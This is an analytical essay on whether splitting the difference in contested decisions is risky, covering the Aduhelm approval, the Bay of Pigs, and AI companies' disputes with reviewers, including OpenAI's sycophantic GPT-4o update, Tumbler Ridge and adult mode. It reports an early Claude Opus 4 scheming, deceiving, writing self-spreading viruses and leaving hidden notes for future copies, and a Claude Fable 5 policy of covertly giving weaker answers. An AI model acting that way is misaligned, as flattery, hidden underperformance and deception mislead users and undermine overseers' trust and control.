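Whether accelerated approval made sense depended on whether clearing amyloid predicts a benefit. The statisticians found little or no link between amyloid loss and benefit in individual patients, even in the successful trial. The clinical pharmacologists replied that comparing individual patients can mislead, and that groups of patients who lost more amyloid did decline more slowly. Outside experts could have helped settle this argument, but the FDA did not consult its advisers again. On the day of the approval, Dunn, who ran the Office of Neuroscience, told them that their meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval because it had focused on evidence of clinical benefit (*Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, 2021). Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

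The FDA had also changed its position on amyloid. In its 2018 guidance, the agency found no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on markers such as amyloid would predict a benefit. It told the House committees that it had since relied on data from Aduhelm and two similar drugs, not all of which was available when the advisers met. The new evidence was a good reason to reconsider, but also to consult the advisers again.

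The FDA's statisticians had little time to comment on the briefing document that the neuroscience office wrote with Biogen for the advisers' meeting. They first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after writing began. An internal FDA review later found that the document had not given the two views equal weight, and that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's own staff disagreed so much. The health department's inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its new council on accelerated approval must give advice. The FDA did not agree, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without the FDA having carried it out.

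The approval was probably not riskier than both alternatives. It exposed patients to side effects and costs that a rejection would have spared them, but standard approval would have done the same without requiring another trial. But the decision was much closer to standard approval than its name suggests. At first, the label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Most of the council had wanted a trial before approval, but the FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish the confirmatory trial, so patients could have taken the drug for eight years before anyone knew whether it worked.

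Few patients took Aduhelm, which earned only $3 million in 2021. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. Several major hospitals and insurers declined to offer or cover the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to people in approved studies. Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial after failing to find partners or outside financing. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy. Patients with a prescription could continue until 1 November 2024, according to BrightFocus' *Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued* (2024).

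The sceptics' main gain from the compromise, a trial to settle whether Aduhelm worked, therefore never produced a result. Supporters of the compromise can point to lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 and standard approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial verified a benefit. In Pink Sheet's *Relitigating Aduhelm*, Cavazzoni argued that the work on Aduhelm had greatly improved the agency's understanding of amyloid. Lecanemab makes the FDA's judgment about amyloid look better than it did in 2021, but it doesn't show that Aduhelm worked. Lecanemab's standard approval was also based on the sort of trial that most of the council had wanted for Aduhelm.

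### The Bay of Pigs: a quieter invasion

In 1960, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began training Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. By the time John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA planned to land them near Trinidad, a city on Cuba's south coast. Air strikes would first destroy Castro's small air force. If the landing failed, the exiles could retreat into the nearby Escambray mountains, where other opponents of Castro were already fighting.

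The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, reviewed this plan in February and gave it a "fair chance" of ultimate success. General David Gray, who led the review, later explained that by "fair" he had meant odds of about three to one against, which Kennedy doesn't seem to have known.

Kennedy wanted to be rid of Castro without appearing responsible. On 11 March, he rejected the Trinidad plan as too spectacular and asked for something quieter. Within days, the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, a remote inlet about 80 miles from the mountains, with swamps in between, and scheduled it for night. Shortly before the first air strike, on 15 April, Kennedy had the number of bombers cut roughly in half. The next evening, he cancelled a second strike, due at dawn on the day of the landing. Castro's surviving planes knocked out two supply ships carrying much of the ammunition.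 Of about 1,400 exiles, more than 100 died and nearly 1,200 were captured.

Few of the people involved had wanted this version. In March, the Joint Chiefs called the Bay of Pigs the best of three quieter plans but still preferred Trinidad. The CIA's Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, accepted the changes rather than see it cancelled. About a week before the landing, Jacob Esterline and Jack Hawkins, the officers who managed the operation daily, went to Bissell's house to tell him that it would fail and that they wanted to resign. He persuaded them to stay. Senator William Fulbright, the diplomat Chester Bowles and Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger opposed any invasion.

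But the plan was close to what Kennedy had asked for, and when he polled his advisers on 4 April, almost all of them supported it. Some may have done so against their better judgment. Schlesinger, who opposed the plan in private memos, later blamed himself for saying so little in the meetings. So the final plan was hardly anyone's first choice, except perhaps the president's, but not everyone rejected it.

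### Was it worse than both alternatives?

Compared with no invasion, the final plan was a poor bet even before it failed. Suppose success is worth *V*, failure costs *F* and the chance of success is *p*. An invasion is better than doing nothing only if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Gray judged the odds against the Trinidad plan to be three to one. At those odds, a plan is worth trying only if the benefit of success is more than three times the harm of failure. At nine to one against, the benefit must be more than nine times the harm. Moving the landing and cutting the air strikes made success less likely, and the loss of an escape route made failure more harmful.

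Kennedy expected the changes to help politically, since a quiet failure would embarrass the United States less than a loud one. But newspapers had reported on the exiles' training months earlier, and the cover story for the first air strike, that Cuban pilots had defected and bombed their own bases, was soon disproved. The changes made the landing too quiet to win, but it was still too large to hide, so they brought almost no political benefit. A safeguard that does nothing until it reaches full strength has a similar problem when it is only partly applied.

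Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned that cancelling would leave the government with a "disposal problem" with more than a thousand armed and angry exiles, who would tell everyone that Kennedy had lost his nerve. That would have been awkward, but it is hard to believe it would have been worse than what happened.

Whether the compromise was worse than a full operation depends on which full operation it is compared with. The military planners judged the final plan worse than the original Trinidad plan, which had a better chance of success and offered a way out. But at Trinidad, too, about 1,400 men would have faced a much larger army and militia, and a longer battle could have drawn in American troops. An open American invasion would probably have defeated Castro's army, but it would have killed far more people, and Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against West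 Berlin. The compromise was probably riskier than either doing nothing or the Trinidad plan, but not riskier than an American invasion.

General Maxwell Taylor's official inquiry into the Bay of Pigs landing came close to saying that either extreme would have been better. It concluded that by about November 1960 the government should have recognised that it could not keep such a large operation secret. The government should then have handed the landing to the Defense Department and tried to hide only the extent of American involvement or, failing that, abandoned the project. But the other three members of the inquiry were CIA director Allen Dulles, the chief of naval operations and the president's brother, who all had reputations to protect.

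Other accounts put less weight on the compromise. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, blamed his own agency in 1961 for poor organisation, bad intelligence and failing to tell the president that the project had grown too big to keep secret. Jack Pfeiffer, a CIA historian, later defended the agency and held the White House more responsible. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves to preserve a pleasant unity, which would mean the problem was too little open disagreement.

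The historian Piero Gleijeses offered another explanation in *Ships in the Night* (1995). The CIA assumed that Kennedy would send in American forces rather than let the exiles lose, despite what he had said beforehand. The White House assumed that if things went badly the exiles could escape into the mountains, which the move to the Bay of Pigs had made almost impossible. Each side could accept the plan because it was counting on a safeguard that didn't exist. A compromise can hide such a misunderstanding, especially if people keep changing the plan until the last evening. But the Trinidad plan was also more likely to fail than to succeed, so the compromise can't be the whole explanation.

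### The compromises nobody investigates

These cases are well documented because they went wrong or caused a scandal. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, and hardly anyone studies the ones that turned out well. The inspector general's review of accelerated approvals used a better sample of 24 drugs, made up of 10 that critics had already named, including Aduhelm, and 14 chosen at random from the rest. Only three of the 24 raised serious concerns about how the FDA had used the accelerated route. But the sample includes only accelerated approvals, so it can't show how drugs fared when the FDA chose an alternative.

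Testing whether splitting the difference makes failure more likely requires counting both failures and successes, with and without a compromise. The following figures are invented.

| How the dispute ended | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One side won | 20 | 980 | 2% |

Here compromise is the safer way to settle a dispute, yet somebody who collected only failed compromises would have ten alarming stories to tell.

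Famous cases for the other cells are easy to find. In January 1986, engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Their managers overruled them rather than compromise, and seven astronauts died. In October 1962, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and others wanted to rely on diplomacy. Kennedy chose a middle course, a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. If the blockade had led to war, people might now cite it as the standard example of a bad compromise.

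Deciding what to count as a failure takes judgment. The lining at Davis-Besse held, so a list of nuclear accidents would leave the case out, although the plant may have been close to disaster. Aduhelm failed commercially, but nobody knows whether a completed trial would have shown a benefit.

Meserve was also right to worry that knowing the outcome distorts people's judgment of the decision. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended think the ending was easier to predict. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse if the patient had died, even though the odds beforehand were the same.

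A partial remedy is to rely on what people wrote before they knew the result. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse exceeded the agency's own limits before anyone had seen the hole. Before Aduhelm went on sale, the FDA's council recommended a third trial, and the Joint Chiefs stated their preference for Trinidad a month before the landing. The story of the two CIA officers who tried to resign is weaker evidence because it rests largely on what they said many years later.

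## When AI companies' reviewers objected, did the company compromise?

Outsiders know less about disputes at AI companies than about Davis-Besse or Aduhelm, because they rely mostly on leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own accounts. In the best-known cases, the company released its product more or less as planned, or dropped it later for its own reasons. Hardly any ended in a compromise that the objectors are known to have accepted.

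### Features that had not passed review

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that once a model reached certain capability levels, staff from both companies wrote up its risks and how they had tested it, and the board reviewed the documents. Microsoft said the board had done this for several models, including GPT-4.

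In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the board had approved only one of them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account in its summary of a book by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed it.

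A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said it didn't need to go before the joint board. OpenAI's lead counsel denied this. Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous leak, but it is still one person's account of a conversation.

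Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations, who answered on the assumption that it was true. Schizer thought a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion about how boards should behave, so his answer is not evidence of what happened.

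Altman's published replies are general. Under cross-examination he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to The Mendocino Voice. In 2024, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI responded by pointing to an outside review of his brief dismissal in November 2023. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) quotes the review's conclusion that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. That conclusion is about why they dismissed Altman, so Toner's claim could be true even if they did so for another reason.

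The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the directors or Murati about the joint board.

People who accept the same facts also disagree about whether this was a safety dispute. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* concludes from Hagey's reporting that safety concerns were central to Altman's dismissal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, concludes from the same reporting that they were not. He thinks Altman's dishonesty was enough to justify the dismissal, and that releasing GPT-4 Turbo without the joint board's review was "not crazy". Murati testified that her own complaint was about "Sam creating chaos", not safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management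 Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

None of these episodes was a compromise, but it is hard to call them overrides either. If the joint board approved only one of three GPT-4 features, it may have objected to the other two or not finished reviewing them. OpenAI overrode the board only if it released them despite an objection. The clearest damage was to the directors' ability to intervene. Directors can reverse a decision to overrule a reviewer only if they know about it, and they have no reason to ask if they believe all three features have passed. Another former director, Natasha McCauley, testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

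### Bard and the word "experiment"

Google's staff objected more clearly to Bard, the chatbot the company launched in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. The *New York Times* reported that April that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group had recommended blocking the release because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that other employees who had tried Bard called it "a pathological liar", and that it had given advice on scuba diving that could have killed someone.

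Gennai disputed part of this, telling the *Times* that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch and to add further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had limited the launch because of the internal debate, which would make it a compromise, but the reviewers said the company had overruled them.

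Google called Bard an experiment and at first offered it only to adults in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list, which reduced exposure. The guardrails presumably prevented some bad answers. The disclaimers would have helped only users who read them and then checked Bard's answers. The waiting list was probably the most substantial of these concessions, and it lasted about seven weeks. On 10 May, Google dropped it and opened Bard to people in more than 180 countries, while still calling it an experiment.

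Calling Bard an experiment did not limit the number of users, and Google did not publish what result would end the experiment. The label may also have weakened the reviewers, who had opposed the launch. Gennai told the *Times* that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

Google mostly overrode its reviewers, though it did briefly limit access. It may still have made the right decision. No harm as serious as the reviewers' worst examples has come to light, although it would be hard to trace an injury to a chatbot's bad advice. To justify a delay, the reviewers would also have had to show that it would fix the problem, since every chatbot of the time made things up.

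### An update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's GPT-4o model caused two disputes a year apart. The first came before its launch in May 2024, when, according to the *Washington Post*, safety staff had to squeeze their tests into about a week to meet a date executives had already chosen. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

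The later dispute is better documented because OpenAI described it in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

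OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the update's automated test results looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers, experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model, had said that the update's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

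The company then considered whether to withhold the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It decided to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers. OpenAI doesn't say in its account that any tester asked it to hold the update back, so the testers may not have clearly argued against releasing it. Such a vague warning is also hard to act on. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and that relying on personal impressions feels risky when a hundred or more other signals look fine.

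The testers' unease should have counted for more if the other tests couldn't have detected the problem. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and 80% of faulty updates and 30% of good ones make testers uneasy. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 23%. If 90% of good updates but only 20% of faulty ones do well in user trials, a good trial result lowers the chance to about 6%. If users like faulty updates just as much as good ones, the chance stays at 23%.

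The trial of GPT-4o was probably closer to the second case. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people, and then judged it partly by the same ratings. A model that had learned to please users was bound to do well with them, at least for a few days, so the trial was prone to miss the same problems as the training.

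The update also combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including the new training signal from ratings, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a person, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes other explanations from staff. A model designer blamed unintended effects of the standing instructions, and the head of model behaviour said the company hadn't built in enough nuance when it used people's feedback.

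OpenAI seems to have considered only two options, launching the update or withholding it. It could have kept the update with the small trial group for a few more weeks while it worked out what was bothering the testers. That would probably have been a good compromise, but only if the company had also measured something other than whether users were happy.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Before this episode, the company could block a model's release over its safety test results, but those tests mostly covered deliberate misuse. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to stop a launch. Afterwards, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, and to have someone explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy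 and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.

OpenAI also committed to blocking launches because of testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good. This gives expert testers more influence than they had in April 2025, but not a veto. The company didn't say how many testers must be uneasy, how uneasy they must be, or who decides if they disagree. An executive who wants to launch could still conclude that the testers' unease is about style. A stricter rule, such as holding back any update that a tester finds odd, would probably delay many good ones. In the invented example above, it would hold back 27 good updates and only 8 faulty ones out of every 100.

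OpenAI quickly withdrew the new version completely. This worked because the company runs the model itself and still had the previous version. By then, users had received several days of bad advice, some of it on deeply personal matters. The company said it had not realised how many people used ChatGPT for advice on such matters.

### Adult mode

The advisers who objected to ChatGPT's "adult mode" were much clearer about what they disliked. In October 2025, Altman suggested letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica, saying the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he announced the feature on X without telling his staff. OpenAI originally planned to release it at the start of 2026.

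In January, OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside experts it had chosen. All eight objected, warning that users could become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Sherwood News, citing the same *Journal* report, says that the council members were "furious" and that OpenAI had told them about a decision to go ahead. If so, OpenAI was informing them more than consulting them. The accounts don't make clear whether the council held a formal vote, but its role was only advisory, so a vote could not have stopped the feature.

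Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, also objected, and had warned colleagues that the safeguards against child exploitation were inadequate. OpenAI dismissed her in early January over allegations that she denies, and says the dismissal had nothing to do with her views on adult mode. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* suggests that OpenAI dismissed her for her criticism, but its evidence is mainly the timing. No published evidence settles why she was dismissed.

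The plan depended on software that estimates whether a user is under 18. In OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on 20 January, the company presented the software both as a way to protect teenagers and as a way to give adults more freedom. But the system initially took about 12% of minors for adults, according to the *Journal*. ChatGPT reportedly had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let through

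0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

minors. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, and the system may have improved since. Still, even an error rate of 1% would have let through a million. OpenAI could have made the check stricter, at the cost of mistaking more adults for minors.

OpenAI did narrow the feature. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a version limited to text. This looks like a compromise, because the company would have kept the feature but given up its most explicit forms. The limit may have been sensible, since it would avoid dangers such as realistic sexual images of real people. But it would have done little about the two problems the council had stressed. People can become dependent on a chatbot through text, and a teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult can still read sexual text.

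No text-only version came out that spring. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". The Decoder reports that OpenAI later postponed the launch indefinitely but said adult mode was still coming.

The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now, but OpenAI didn't attribute this to the council's advice, and it had kept working on adult mode for weeks after the briefing. OpenAI may have listened and preferred not to admit it, or it may have wanted its engineers to work on something else. If its priorities were the reason, the advisers had little influence, and OpenAI could bring the feature back when those priorities change, without having resolved either objection.

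### A tester who advised against release

An outside tester's objection had a more visible effect at Anthropic. In May 2025, the company published a report on its new model, Claude Opus 4, that included findings by Apollo Research. Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even to Anthropic's own staff, because it schemed and deceived people so often when this helped it reach its goals. For example, it had tried to write self-spreading computer viruses and left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

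Anthropic did not release the early version to the public. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed much of it to a fault that made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions. It trained the model further and released a later version, saying the problem was largely fixed. This was closer to an agreement than to a compromise or an override, since the version Anthropic released was not the one Apollo had objected to. But the evidence that the fix had worked came mainly from Anthropic's tests, so readers had to rely on the company to judge whether it had met Apollo's objection.

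Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company's reasoning without opposing its decision. In October 2025, the testing organisation METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the arguments for this less convincing than Anthropic did. Such a disagreement is a reason to provide better evidence next time, not to compromise over the release.

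### How often did anyone compromise?

The companies most clearly overrode their reviewers on Bard and OpenAI's April 2025 update, although Google at first limited access to Bard and OpenAI soon reversed its decision. OpenAI was heading for another override on adult mode when it postponed the release. Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 instead of negotiating over how to release it. The early GPT-4 disputes can't be classified without knowing what the joint board objected to and which features were released anyway. Bard is the closest case to a compromise, but there is no sign that the two reviewers who wanted to block it accepted the terms.

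We can't conclude that AI companies rarely compromise with their reviewers. Suppose 100 disputes end in the following ways, and that people are much more likely to leak, sue or publish after some outcomes than after others. The figures are invented.

| How the dispute ended | Disputes | Chance of becoming public | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Withdrawal | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
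| Override | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |

Overrides would then make up about 71% of the public cases but only 20% of all disputes. The real chances of a dispute becoming public are unknown, but they are probably higher for overrides than for compromises. A reviewer whose recommendation a manager deleted has much more reason to call a journalist than one who asked for six weeks and got four.

The people who do speak often have something at stake. Mowshowitz infers that Murati, who now runs a competing AI company, was a main source for the *Journal*'s account of Altman's dismissal. Musk owns another competitor, and OpenAI argued that his lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These interests don't make their evidence false, but they help explain why it focuses on Altman's character and includes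 little about what the safety reviewers found.

Others stay silent for reasons unrelated to how serious the dispute was. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed, and threatened to take away their shares if they refused. The directors who dismissed Altman gave the public almost no explanation, apparently to protect their sources. The record also rests on fewer sources than it appears to, since nearly everything published about the adult-mode briefing comes from a single *Journal* report.

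Company accounts have a different bias, because companies have little reason to describe a launch that went well despite a tester's misgivings, or one they delayed because of a worry that turned out to be groundless. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update after users had noticed the flattery and the company had withdrawn the update. Its account was unusually frank, and without it the public might never have learned of those doubts. But it doesn't mention whether any of the four other major updates OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 had also felt off to testers. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the testers have good instincts or were uneasy about every update and happened to be right once.

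## What became of the middle courses AI companies took?

A decision can fall between two clear alternatives even if nobody argued for either, and outsiders who see only the result may imagine a dispute that never happened. All five decisions in this table look like middle courses, but journalists have reported that the company's staff disagreed beforehand in only one, the ban on a ChatGPT user who later carried out a mass shooting.

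| Decision | One alternative | Middle course | Other alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's violent chats, 2025 | Leave the account open | Ban the account without telling the police | Ban it and tell the police |
| Claude Fable 5 and AI development, 2026 | Help fully | Give weaker answers without telling the user | Refuse openly |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publish the whole model | Publish it in stages | Keep it private |
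| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Release to everyone | Start with a few approved partners | Wait until the government has finished testing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Give everyone the unguarded model | Guarded model for everyone, less guarded one for a few | Give nobody but a few defenders access |

### A ban without a report to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children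 and an education assistant at a school, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

OpenAI explained its decision to the Canadian government 16 days after the attack. The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the minister for AI that staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the messages, which was the threshold for a report. She added that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use its products responsibly.

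Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the same *Journal* report but describes a group of staff debating the question and deciding against alerting police. In lawsuits filed in September 2026, thirty people who were at the school allege that the company's investigators recommended alerting police and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.

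The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means they believe it but can't yet prove it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. In the statement quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a report.

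Banning the account without reporting it was closer to an override than a compromise, although a ban falls between doing nothing and making a report. The known dispute was over whether to add a report to the ban, and the people who wanted one lost, as did the reviewers who objected to launches that went ahead. Nothing published mentions anyone who wanted to leave the account open.

### OpenAI's apology and the lawsuits

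O'Leary's letter also said that OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it contacts the police, and that experts in mental health and behaviour now help it assess difficult cases. OpenAI promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

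OpenAI began revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. It apparently did not apply the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, or it would presumably have found this one. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the minister, Evan Solomon, later asked the company to re-examine the past year's flagged messages, and that Altman told him this was already under way.

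Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The changes are also voluntary. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) points out that OpenAI can reverse them at any time and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

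Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and the September lawsuits brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed the company for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later, the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

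### Was a ban alone riskier than both alternatives?

Two of the three complaints about middle policies, that they are nobody's first choice and that nobody finds them acceptable, don't apply here. Whoever made the decision seems to have preferred a ban without a report, and the employees who wanted a report presumably thought a ban was better than nothing.

The complaint that the ban was riskier than both alternatives is harder to judge. Banning the account without a report was very probably riskier for the town than banning it with one, because a report would have given the police a chance to intervene. Whether the ban was also riskier than leaving the account open depends on what OpenAI would have done with it. If staff had kept reading the messages, they might have seen the user's plans become specific enough to report. OpenAI lost track of the user when it banned the account, and the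 user went on talking to ChatGPT through the second account.

Let *b* be the chance that a ban by itself prevents an attack, *r* the chance that an open account produces messages that lead to a report in time, and *s* the chance that a report stops the attack. If watching an open account helps only by leading to a report, a ban alone is riskier than watching when

*b* < *r* × *s*

Suppose a report stops half of all attacks, and 40% of accounts left open would produce a warning clear enough to report. Watching those accounts would then prevent 20% of attacks. If a ban prevents only 5%, it is riskier than either watching or reporting. If it prevents 30%, because some users lose a source of encouragement or help, it is safer than watching but still riskier than reporting. These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI has the information needed to replace them with real ones.

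Some of that information could still come out. The messages from both accounts would show whether the user's plans became more specific after June 2025, and so whether continued monitoring would have led to a report. The police files might show what officers already knew and whether they had legal grounds to act on such a report. One failed ban doesn't show how often bans fail, but OpenAI's records of other banned users could show how many came back under another name.

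A fair comparison also has to include reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent messages, and two of those users will go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would give the police 5,000 names for each attacker. But if worried employees picked out 100 accounts, including one of the two attackers, the police would get 100 names for one attacker they could stop. The case for trusting the employees who wanted a report in June 2025 therefore depends partly on how many other accounts had worried them as much. The second look at a year of flagged messages that Solomon requested could help to show this, if OpenAI publishes the numbers.

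BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that Canadian experts urged caution after the shooting, and describes how hard it is to weigh public safety against surveillance by companies and governments. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, describes reported talks about a third option, in which Canadian experts would read flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would take the decision away from a company with its own interests at stake and spare most users a visit from the police, but it would also expose private conversations to more strangers.

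### Weaker answers that users could not detect

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wanted to avoid helping other companies build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. It chose to weaken the model's answers to requests for such help without telling the user, rather than let the model help or have it openly refuse. To do this, Anthropic would alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal activity, or use a slightly retrained version. Requests about cybersecurity or biology instead went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

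Anthropic did disclose the policy, in a paragraph of its 319-page report on the model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within hours, people who normally disagree about AI safety were attacking the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

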